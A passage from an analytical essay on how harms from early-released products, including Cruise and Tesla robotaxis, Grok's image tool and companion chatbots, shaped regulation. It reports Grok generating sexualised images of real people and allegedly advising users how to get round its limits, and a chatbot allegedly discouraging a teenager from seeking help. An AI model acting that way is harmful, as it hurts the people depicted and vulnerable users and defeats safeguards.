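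Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, fared very differently. In August 2023 California's utilities commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had objected, after recording 55 times that driverless cars got in its way, but the city had no power over the permits. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

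Cruise's staff did not tell officials about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later, its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo had no part in the collision, and in March 2024 the state allowed it to expand to Los Angeles.

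California's legislature did respond, but modestly. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a human operator in heavy driverless lorries. He signed a milder bill that, from July 2026, lets police issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic rules.

### The rules in late 2026

Federal car standards still assume that a car has a driver. In July 2022 Amazon's Zoox certified that its robotaxi, which had no steering wheel, met the standards. NHTSA began investigating the certification the following March, and Zoox eventually agreed to stop claiming compliance, according to Gear Live (2026). In July 2026 the agency gave Zoox an exemption to operate commercially.

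Tesla did not apply for one. By early September it was carrying passengers in Austin in its Cybercab, which has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's claim that the car meets the standards. In an Ars Technica interview quoted by Techdirt, Ann Carlson, who once ran the agency, called the investigation a sign that NHTSA was "super frustrated with Tesla".

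But in June the agency had already proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes the launch as a bet on the planned rule changes, and quotes a Tesla executive who said of the agency, "I feel like we have a partner there". This is regulatory entrepreneurship with a regulator that already agrees about where the law should end up, and that objects to Tesla's timing more than to its design.

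Tesla's earlier robotaxis, adapted from ordinary models, had 14 incidents between June 2025 and early 2026, according to TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab*. That is one every 57,000 miles, compared with one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers by Tesla's own benchmark. The comparison is rough, because companies must report bumps that human drivers often don't, and the other driver may have been at fault. The incidents did not stop Tesla from launching the Cybercab.

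Some proposals would add rules rather than loosen them. In July the administration was also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, in response to mishaps, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). States are also writing rules for driverless lorries amid public wariness and litigation, according to Chenoweth's *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026).

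### Which circumstances matter

| Harm | Response | Who wrote it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sofia Liu's death, 2013 | Insurance law in under nine months | Legislator, with insurers' approval | Restricted and legalised |
| No single event | Ride-hailing laws overriding cities in 41 states by 2018 | Uber, in several states | Mostly legalised |
| Deaths involving Autopilot, from 2016 | Crash reporting in 2021, recall in 2023 | NHTSA | Mild restriction |
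| Elaine Herzberg's death, 2018 | Suspension in 8 days, state law in 2021 | Governor, then legislature | Stopped one company, legalised the practice |
| Cruise collision, 2023 | Suspension in 22 days | State licensing agency | Stopped one company |

Harm quickly led to penalties but rarely to restrictive laws. It is hard to say which circumstances mattered most, because there are so few cases and the circumstances tend to occur together.

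California's power to withdraw permission best explains how quickly it acted. Its licensing agency only had to find that Cruise's cars were unsafe. NHTSA gives no permission, so to get Tesla's cars changed it had to build a case that they were defective. But California had just expanded Cruise's permission despite the fire department's complaints. Permits make it easy for officials to respond to an accident but do less to make them act on near misses.

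Harm from a release provokes new rules only if there is someone to blame. But if the blame falls on one company, the authorities can easily respond by acting against it without changing the rules for anyone else. Arizona and California each removed one company, and its main competitor grew. By the time Congress strengthened the 1966 car safety bill, the public blamed the whole industry, even though only General Motors had hired the detectives.

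Officials also seem to act faster when the victims did not choose the risk. Sofia Liu, Elaine Herzberg and the woman in San Francisco were all pedestrians, and officials acted within months or days. Most of the people who died using Autopilot were Tesla's customers, who had agreed to supervise it, and officials took years to act. The pilot who died testing SpaceShipTwo had accepted the danger, and no rule followed. Bystanders can still be blamed, though. The NTSB's report on Herzberg's death includes her drug use and that she crossed outside a crosswalk.

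The number of users affected the severity of the response more than its speed. Uber's test cars had carried no passengers since November 2017, and Cruise had only a few hundred cars on the road, so stopping them inconvenienced few people. Switching off Autopilot would have angered two million owners. But the number of users can't be the whole explanation, because Tesla was far smaller in 2016, when NHTSA closed its first investigation of Tesla with no action.

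### Does early release teach regulators what to regulate?

A more respectable argument for permissive release is that nobody can write sensible rules for a product that nobody has used. NHTSA lost cases over its early standards partly because it had no real-world evidence for them. Driverless cars also make mistakes that are hard to anticipate. A regulator drafting rules in 2015 would probably not have considered what a car should do if it stops with a person underneath.

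Regulators learn from a release only if someone tells them what happened. Arizona had Uber's cars on its roads for more than a year and gathered no safety data on them. Ride-hailing companies sometimes tried to keep officials from finding out what they were doing. Borkholder and colleagues report that Uber used software called Greyball to identify officials and stop them from ordering rides. Portland's transport bureau found that Uber had refused 29 ride requests from the bureau's enforcement officers over 16 days.

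The company usually learns more than the regulator. After the Tempe crash, Uber rewrote its software to allow for jaywalkers. In its simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber told the NTSB about this, but nothing required other companies to make the same change.

Learning also takes time, and the product spreads in the meantime. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that a new technology is easy to change but its harms are hard to foresee, and that by the time the harms are clear, it has become expensive to change. The best way round this is probably limited release under a revocable permit, with compulsory crash reports, and California's system comes closest to it. Companies can avoid California's rules by going to another state, as Uber did in 2016. Tesla launched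 its robotaxi service in Texas in June 2025, when the state did not require a permit. That month Texas passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation, which officials can suspend or revoke, before running driverless vehicles commercially.

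## Which events change the law, and do the rules last?

California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Almost five years after the Facebook disclosures, the House and the Senate still disagreed about a duty of care. The size of the harm can't explain the difference in speed, since Cruise had injured one woman while Instagram's critics were worried about millions of teenagers.

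The table compares thirteen events on five conditions that might explain which ones changed the law. "Draft" means someone had a worked-out proposal before the event, and "agency" means officials could already act against the product. Every event got wide attention, and legislators later proposed bills on the subject each time, so the last three columns cover the other outcomes.

| Event | Draft | Clear culprit | Sympathetic victims | Agency | Opposition | New law | Dealt with the cause? | Lasted? |
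| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Weak | 8 months | Yes | Yes |
| Thalidomide (US), 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakened | 3 months | Partly | Yes |
| GM's detectives, 1966 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weakened | 6 months | Partly | Partly |
| Firestone tyres, 2000 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | 3 months | Partly | Partly |
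| Cambridge Analytica (California), 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Weakened | 3 months | Partly | Yes |
| Christchurch (Australia), 2019 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Weak | 20 days | Partly | Yes |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate | 22 months | Yes | Partly |
| Vioxx, 2004 | No | Yes | Hard to identify | Partly | Moderate | 36 months | Yes | Yes |
| Ford Pinto, 1977 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong | None | – | – |
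| Facebook disclosures (US), 2021 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Strong | None by August 2026 | – | – |
| Uber crash (Arizona), 2018 | No | Shared | Partly | Yes | Strong | 3 years, permissive | No | – |
| Cruise collision (California), 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate | 11 months, mild | No | Too recent |
| Washington air collision, 2025 | Yes | Shared | Yes | Yes | Strong | None by early December 2026 | – | – |

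The first seven events each led within two years to a law that dealt with at least part of the cause, and the other six did not. All seven had a clear culprit, but so did four of the other six. Both groups also include events with sympathetic victims and events where a draft law was ready. When the Pinto exposé came out, the fuel-tank rule was already in force, and the NTSB had been recommending better collision warnings for 17 years before the Washington crash. Australia had no draft ready, but its law was short enough to pass without one.

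The slower cases more often had an agency with the power to act. Officials recalled the Pinto, stopped Uber's tests in Arizona and suspended Cruise, and each action left legislators with less to do. So the lack of a new statute doesn't always mean that regulation failed.

The strength of the opposition best separates the quick cases from the slower ones. It was strong in four of the six slower cases and in none of the quick ones. But it is also the hardest column to fill in fairly, because opponents who lost look weak afterwards. Three entries are "weakened" because the event itself reduced the opposition, which is supposed to explain the event's effect, so nobody could have filled them in beforehand.

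This table can suggest causes but can't prove them, because it covers only 13 events, and five conditions make 32 combinations even if each condition can only be present or absent. The events are also all famous, so the table leaves out harms that met the same conditions but went unnoticed.

### The contest over blame

A culprit helps change the law because it strengthens one side's case. In *Crisis exploitation*, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell describe a crisis as a contest between interpretations. A crisis threatens both officials' careers and the policies they defend, so officials and their critics compete to establish what happened, who was to blame and what should follow.

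People in this contest tend to take one of three positions. Some call the event unfortunate but without wider meaning. Others see the alarm as a threat to arrangements that basically work, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. Critics say the event exposed arrangements that have to change. The Department of Agriculture's report on the 1937 poisoning took this position, and a photograph of one dead girl helped make it persuasive.

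A harm can lead to blame without a change in policy, as the Cruise case showed. Legislators may even find it easier to leave a rule alone once someone has been held responsible.

The facts limit what each side can plausibly say, but perhaps only slightly. MILAB's *New publication on illiberal policy frames and crisis narratives* (2025) summarises a study of how politicians in Austria, Germany, Hungary and the United States talked about migration and COVID-19. Their use of illiberal arguments did not closely follow the number of asylum seekers or COVID casualties. The researchers describe this as sustained fear-mongering, which fits somewhat poorly with the idea that politicians wait for a crisis and then exploit it. A politician who constantly warns of danger will also seem to have responded to whichever event comes next.

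### How alarm spreads

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explain why one event becomes a national cause while a similar one is forgotten. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein argue that this habit can reinforce itself. As more people talk about a danger, it comes to mind more easily and seems more likely, which leads still more people to talk about it.

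An availability cascade keeps going because people who know little about a risk reasonably take other people's concern as evidence, and because people who privately doubt the danger may keep quiet or join in to avoid seeming callous. Activists, companies and officials who understand the process try to start cascades that suit them. Environmental groups publicised Love Canal for this purpose, and businesses that wanted to limit lawsuits publicised unusually large damages awards.

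A threshold model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Kuran and Sunstein cite, shows how fragile such a process can be. Suppose that each of 100 legislators will support a bill once enough colleagues do. The first needs no supporters, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The bill gets all 100 votes. If the second legislator needs two supporters instead of one, the bill gets only one vote, although the harm, the bill and the other 99 legislators are the same. Real legislators' thresholds are not spaced so evenly, but if politics works even partly like this, two almost identical accidents can have very different results, and no table of conditions would predict them well.

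Kuran and Sunstein think cascades often do good by forcing attention to neglected problems. They also think some produce wasteful law, and they count the response to Love Canal among the costly mistakes. They would give civil servants more protection from public pressure, subject rules to cost-benefit analysis and peer review, and publish scientific information about risks in one place.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that arguments about risk are partly arguments about how people should live, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. They want procedures that are both rational and responsive to the public, which they admit is difficult. Cost-benefit analysis also gives little weight to accidents that have not happened yet, which helped to delay the FAA's collision-warning rule.

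### When events lead to treaties

An essay in The Option Space, a newsletter about AI geopolitics, lists five conditions for an alarming event to lead to an international agreement: an established body that can bring governments together, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, governments whose interests align, and a solution that is ready to use. All but the cross-border harm closely resemble the table's agency, culprit, opposition and draft columns.

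The 1986 Chernobyl accident met all five conditions. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union had admitted to an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and treaty drafters, and the Soviet Union was a member. Governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, one on giving early notice of an accident and the other on helping afterwards. Neither required safer reactors, and governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994.

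The essay contrasts Chernobyl with Fukushima, which had the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan. The comparison is weaker than it looks because by 2011 governments already had the conventions they had lacked in 1986. COVID-19 is better evidence that a severe event may not produce strong rules. It spread worldwide, and the World Health Organization already existed to respond, but governments disputed the virus's origin and competed for vaccines. The resulting Pandemic Agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

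Scientists proposed in 1974 that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, but the chemical industry held off regulation for about ten years. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made the danger vivid, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. By then, according to the essay, DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and switched to supporting a treaty. Governments had also signed a framework convention on ozone in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole. So the hole probably sped up an agreement that was already on its way and made it stricter.

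The essay fairly describes its conditions as "a rough map". Its cases are well known, and the writer could see how each had ended before deciding which conditions it met. One condition, aligned interests, is also close to the outcome itself, since governments that agree on what they want are likely to sign a treaty.

### What haste does to a rule

In May 1991, a pit bull terrier badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, England. By 12 August, the Dangerous Dogs Act was in force, banning pit bulls and a few other types of dog unless their owners met strict conditions. *Then They Came for the Dogs!* (Hallsworth, 2011) describes a moral panic followed by a knee-jerk response. A British judge called the Act "notoriously ill-conceived" in 2008, according to *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025). Parliament amended it in 1997 and 2014 to make it clearer and more consistent.

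Enforcement did not last well either. *Responses to the issue of status dogs* (Harding, 2022) reports that the regulation scholars Martin Lodge and Christopher Hood, in a 2002 article on the Act and its aftermath, found police enforcement "patchy" after a short vigorous period. Even so, in 2000, after Germany had restricted some breeds, a minister told MPs that the amended British Act was adequate and that the government had not assessed the German measures (UK Parliament, *Dog Breed Bans (Germany)*).

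A quick reform can also weaken protection against a different danger. After September 11, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that nothing about the attacks called for this, since the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well and the failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. The law also took away FEMA's preparedness work, which Congress restored in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. FEMA had been in decline before the attacks, so the reorganisation was only part of the problem.

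The fullest criticism of laws passed after crises concerns finance. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) examines four of the act's requirements. Companies had to have independent audit committees, and executives had to certify the accounts. Companies could no longer buy certain non-audit services from their auditors or lend money to their executives.

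Romano, a law professor at Yale, found that research available in 2002 suggested the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's corporate governance rules would do investors little good, but legislators ignored it. Campaigners had for years wanted independent directors and a split between auditing and consulting, and Enron's collapse gave them an opening. The Senate added the ban on company loans to executives without debate. The rules were expensive for smaller companies. In one small sample, medium-sized firms' cash payments to outside directors rose from $21,688 in 2001 to $40,783 in 2004.

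She sees the same pattern in earlier laws. When American farm prices collapsed after the First World War, Congress regulated trading in grain futures, although the real problem was an oversupply of grain. But her criticism covers only part of Sarbanes-Oxley, and she did not assess the new board that oversees auditors, for example. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the Act was unevenly drafted but thinks it improved how companies are run. He also says nobody yet had the data to tell whether some provisions were worth their cost.

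Haste alone doesn't explain why some of these rules were poor. It probably matters more whether the people who wrote a quick law understood the cause of the harm before the event. The premarket review clause of 1938 was also a quick response, but the officials who wanted it had spent years studying how the old law failed. The dogs Act regulated types of dog, which are hard to define and don't reliably predict which animals will bite.

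### Do strict rules last?

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks that rules loosen as public attention fades. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), he calls this pattern the "regulatory sine curve". An angry public gets a tough law after a crisis. Then the public moves on, and the industry, a smaller, richer and better organised group, gets the law loosened piece by piece. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the 2008 financial crisis.

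By 2018 regulators had still not adopted the limits on bankers' bonuses that the Dodd-Frank Act called for, and they had relaxed its restrictions on banks trading for their own profit. Congress had raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Coffee thought the old figure was probably too low and the new one might be too high. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed with assets of about $210 billion, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, partly blamed the looser rules.

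The laws that followed the crash of 1929 survived almost untouched for about fifty years. Coffee suggests that they had more vivid villains than Dodd-Frank did, and that those villains' conduct better matched what the laws prohibited. Dodd-Frank aimed to stop one bank's failure from bringing down others, a danger few voters understand. Banks could also argue that looser rules meant easier credit, which almost everyone likes. By contrast, he writes, nobody could have campaigned against mutual fund regulation after the financier Bernard Madoff's fraud.

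Coffee traces the cycle back to 1720, but that year's events are a poor example of it. He says an infuriated Parliament banned most private companies after the South Sea Company's shares collapsed, but Parliament passed the ban, the Bubble Act, in June 1720, about three months before the crash. As Coffee himself mentions, the South Sea Company supported the act because it wanted to eliminate competitors.

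Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, argues almost the opposite, that crisis laws are very hard to repeal because the American system makes any change difficult, so each crisis adds another layer of rules. But her own figures partly support Coffee. Four years after Dodd-Frank, regulators had missed 45 per cent of its 280 deadlines and had not even proposed nearly a quarter of the 398 rules it required. Romano is mostly describing the statute, which stays on the books, and Coffee its content and enforcement, which weaken.

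The European Union is an exception to this retreat. Coffee found that it had moved more slowly than the United States after 2008 but, as of 2018, had not reversed course. He thinks this is because no single party or election can change the direction of the European Commission. Veto points can delay a strict law and later make it harder to weaken.

How long a rule lasts probably also depends on whether delay hurts the company. A drug stays off the market until the FDA acts on its application, so companies want the agency to have enough staff and help fund it through fees. When NHTSA doesn't act on a proposed standard, manufacturers carry on as before, which is one reason the agency ended up relying on recalls. Rules that make the company wait should therefore last better than rules that require the regulator to win a series of arguments.

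The Dangerous Dogs Act has outlasted many better laws, and the government extended it to XL bully dogs in 2023. If Coffee is right about organised interests, the Act's survival is to be expected, because dog owners are numerous and scattered and no industry depends on pit bulls. But that also means a law's durability is poor evidence of its quality.

### Would the same rules have passed without a crisis?

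In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) responds to critics such as Romano by arguing that nobody gets to choose between a hasty law and a careful one, because investors are too dispersed to lobby effectively and only a crisis lets political entrepreneurs organise them. He accepts that crisis laws have flaws but says these are usually soon fixed. For example, Sarbanes-Oxley's requirement to check internal financial controls was too expensive for small companies. The auditing regulator eased the rules in 2006, and Congress exempted many newly public companies in 2012.

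Laws passed in calmer times have flaws too. In 2000, when there was no crisis, Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation. Eight years later, losses on such contracts nearly bankrupted the insurance company AIG. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) describes a theory in which entrenched interest groups design financial laws with little input from anyone else, and this theory fits the case better than Romano's. If Congress works this way in quiet periods, a crisis may be the only time when other people have much influence.

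The reply is weaker outside finance, since the EU adopted the GDPR before the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the United States adopted its drone identification rule without a crash prompting it. Financial shocks don't always lead to laws either. Romano points out that little new regulation followed the October 1987 stock market crash, then the largest one-day fall on record.

If both of Coffee's claims are right, the speed-up overstates how much protection a crisis adds. Suppose a crisis brings a rule forward from year T0 to year T1, and the rule loses its force in year T2. The crisis then adds min(T0, T2) − T1 years of protection. A rule that comes 20 years early but stops working after eight adds eight years. The gain could be even smaller if legislators then consider the problem solved and don't return to it.

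It is hard to put numbers into this formula, partly because people disagree about whether the rules worked while in force. Oxford Law Blogs (2020) reports that SRISK, a measure of how much capital financial firms would lack in a crisis, was higher than in 2008. It also cites Natasha Sarin and Larry Summers, who found that the reforms had no material effect on key measures of how much risk banks take. But SRISK is an amount of money, so it tends to rise as banks grow, and nobody knows what it would have been without the reforms.

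Romano would make crisis laws expire unless Congress renews them after a review. She argues that people would know more by then, and that companies might lobby less fiercely if they knew they would get a second chance. Clark (2005), in *Corporate Governance Changes in the Wake of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, also accepts that rushes to reform will always happen and looks for ways to design the laws better.

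An expiry date is risky because it falls after the public has lost interest, when Coffee expects the industry to be strongest. The result probably depends on what expires. Companies wanted the 2007 drug law because it renewed the FDA's review fees. If the law's safety powers had been about to lapse instead, companies could have waited for them to expire.

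## What have harms from released AI products changed?

Most laws that followed harms from AI products are less than two years old, so nobody yet knows whether they will last. It is easier to find out what people had proposed before each harm, because the bills are recent and their dates are recorded.

### Fake nudes and the Take It Down Act

Software that turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude has been easy to get since 2019. That year Virginia extended its law on sharing intimate pictures to cover fakes, and California let the people depicted sue. In December 2022 Representative Joseph Morelle introduced a federal bill against intimate deepfakes, but it did not pass.

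In October 2023 a student at a high school in Aledo, Texas, made fake nudes of several girls. One of them, 14-year-old Elliston Berry, and her mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the images of her. Their senator, Ted Cruz, introduced the Take It Down Act the following June with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House did not vote, so the sponsors reintroduced it in January. This time the House voted 409 to 2 in favor. The bill cleared Congress on 28 April 2025 and President Trump signed it on 19 May (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025), 19 months after the incident at the school.

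The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. Platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal ban took effect at once, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process.

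The TAKE IT DOWN Act's requirement that platforms remove images mattered more than the new crime it created. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, according to the National Association of Counties' article *TAKE IT DOWN Act signed into law*. But Section 230 limited what states could require of platforms.

The Act is also easier on companies than the Kids Online Safety Act would be. It does not require them to change how their products work, and it puts no duty on companies whose software makes the images. Meta and Snap endorsed it. Platforms risk an FTC penalty if they leave up an unlawful picture but are protected from lawsuits if they remove a lawful one in good faith, so their safest policy is to delete whatever people complain about. Civil liberties groups objected for this reason.

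A federal law against fake intimate images was probably coming even without the Texas case. Congress had let victims sue over real images in 2022, and almost nobody wanted to defend fake ones. The Texas case gave the bill a powerful Republican sponsor and a witness, which may have sped up the law by one to three years.

### What xAI allowed

Sexualised fakes flooded X, Elon Musk's social network, more than four months before the duty to remove images took effect. Musk's company xAI, now SpaceX Super Intelligence, makes Grok, the chatbot built into X. According to a lawsuit by Virginia's attorney general, described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the result publicly.

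If the lawsuit is right, this was a permissive release. Virginia argues that most major developers had designed their tools to refuse sexual images, and that xAI declined to. Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. xAI advertised a "spicy mode". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok was approaching an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

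The company gave a different account in a statement quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). It blamed "bad actors" and said it had promptly tightened its protections.

Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok posted differ widely. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of Grok's image posts over a few days, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 65 per cent, or about three million, were sexualised, including images of men and children. Both estimates imply a total of roughly 4.5 million posts, so they differ mainly in what they count as sexualised.

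The group also estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. But its researchers did not look at users' requests, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so the three million total includes invented people as well as real ones and is not a count of victims.

xAI limited image editing to paying users on 9 January 2026. Five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. Virginia's lawsuit claims that charging for the tool "simply made that generation profitable". In November Virginia and Oregon alleged that Grok could still produce such images and would even advise users on getting round its limits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

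### Old powers first

The first official responses relied on existing law. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. By 23 January, some bans had been lifted because of new safety measures, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

In Britain, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act, which covers X because its users share content with each other. But Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act did not allow it to investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. The Act mostly does not cover chatbots that talk to one user at a time and do not search the web. If such a chatbot can produce pornography, the company only has to check users' ages.

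Britain also had a law that was not yet in force. In June 2025 Parliament had made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Ministers announced during the scandal that they would bring the offence into force, and it took effect on 6 February. The speed-up was probably months, and it would not appear in a count of new statutes.

Enforcement has been slower. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom discovered during the investigation that some pornography on X was reachable from accounts whose age X had not checked. X fixed this problem, which had little to do with Grok. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, which it said would help it finish sooner. Nine months after opening the case, it had made no finding. It could fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide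 revenue.

The European Commission opened its own investigation of Grok on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under this law assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or closely tied to it. If she is right, the EU already had a rule against this kind of release, and the company avoided it by leaving Grok out of its reports.

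American states also started with existing laws. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease and desist letter that cited the state's 2019 deepfake law, among others, and gave the company five days to respond (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*). On 23 January more than 30 attorneys general, including several from Republican states, sent the company a joint letter (Wisconsin Department of Justice, 2026). Virginia and Oregon did not sue until 23 November, when they used consumer protection laws.

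The Take It Down Act would have been of limited use even if its removal duty had been in force. It borrows a definition of intimate images that requires nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake image of a woman in a bikini probably isn't covered.

### The EU ban

The main new law came from the EU, through a bill meant to loosen its AI rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to postpone and simplify parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In mid-January 2026, members of the European Parliament said they wanted to add a ban on "nudifier" apps, according to Eunews (2026). Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, thought the existing legal texts were enough.

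Parliament won, and negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May. The regulation came into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a press release on the final vote, companies may not sell a system that can make such images unless it has adequate safeguards to prevent this. The ban covers general image generators like Grok as well as apps built for undressing people. The Digital Services Act did not cover stand-alone apps, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*.

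The same regulation postponed the AI Act's requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. One of the two members who steered it through Parliament told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

A day after the EU's ban on AI nudification began to apply, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but many such sites have no EU office for regulators to fine.

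### Did Grok provoke rules?

Grok is better evidence for the provocation hypothesis than ride-hailing or driverless cars. A company left out safeguards that its competitors used. The harm was public within days and was followed within seven months by a restrictive law that binds every company selling image generators in the EU. Arizona, by contrast, suspended Uber but did not change the state's rules.

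Without these harms, the bill would probably not have included a ban, since the Commission's proposal contained none. The Commission reviews the AI Act's list of banned practices every year, so it might have added one later. Member states must in any case make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime by June 2027. It seems reasonable to estimate that the harms brought the ban on the tools forward by one to three years.

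But the restriction was narrow. Almost no one defends sexual images of real people who have not consented, and a developer can block them and still sell everything else. Parliament could therefore be strict about these images while giving companies more time to meet the requirements they found expensive. The harm led to a ban on one use, but it did not make European legislators stricter about AI in general.

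There are signs of normalisation too. Nudification apps had been harming people for about seven years before the EU banned them. Grok stayed on sale, and some of the countries that blocked it soon lifted their blocks. In the United States, where xAI is based, the Senate passed a bill on 13 January to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them. It had passed a version in 2024 that the House never took up. A better test would be whether a second Grok episode got a weaker reaction than the first, but there has not been a second one yet.

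### Chatbots and self-harm

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or fictional character. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. The story spread widely but prompted no comparable law.

The case that led to change was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. The public learned of it when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October 2024. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denied responsibility.

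State senator Steve Padilla introduced California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, three months after Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it. The bill had already passed the state senate when the Raines sued. So Setzer's death probably prompted the bill, while Raine's could only have helped it through the last stage. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, almost a year after Garcia's lawsuit and seven weeks after the Raines'. New York had already put a shorter set of rules into its budget in May.

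The California law, SB 243, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break and that they are talking to software. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law addresses part of what the parents complained about, but legislators had removed a clause against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them talking, which would have affected the business model more directly. On the day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, saying it was too broad.

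In related laws, Utah regulated mental health chatbots in March 2025, and Illinois barred AI from providing therapy in August. Raine's father and Garcia testified before senators in September, and in October Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. By then, the FTC had ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children.

The companies changed their products sooner than most of the laws required. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. The courts probably put more pressure on them than legislation did. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her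 and several other families in January 2026. Section 230 protects companies from liability for users' posts, but that protection is much harder to claim for words that a company's own software wrote.

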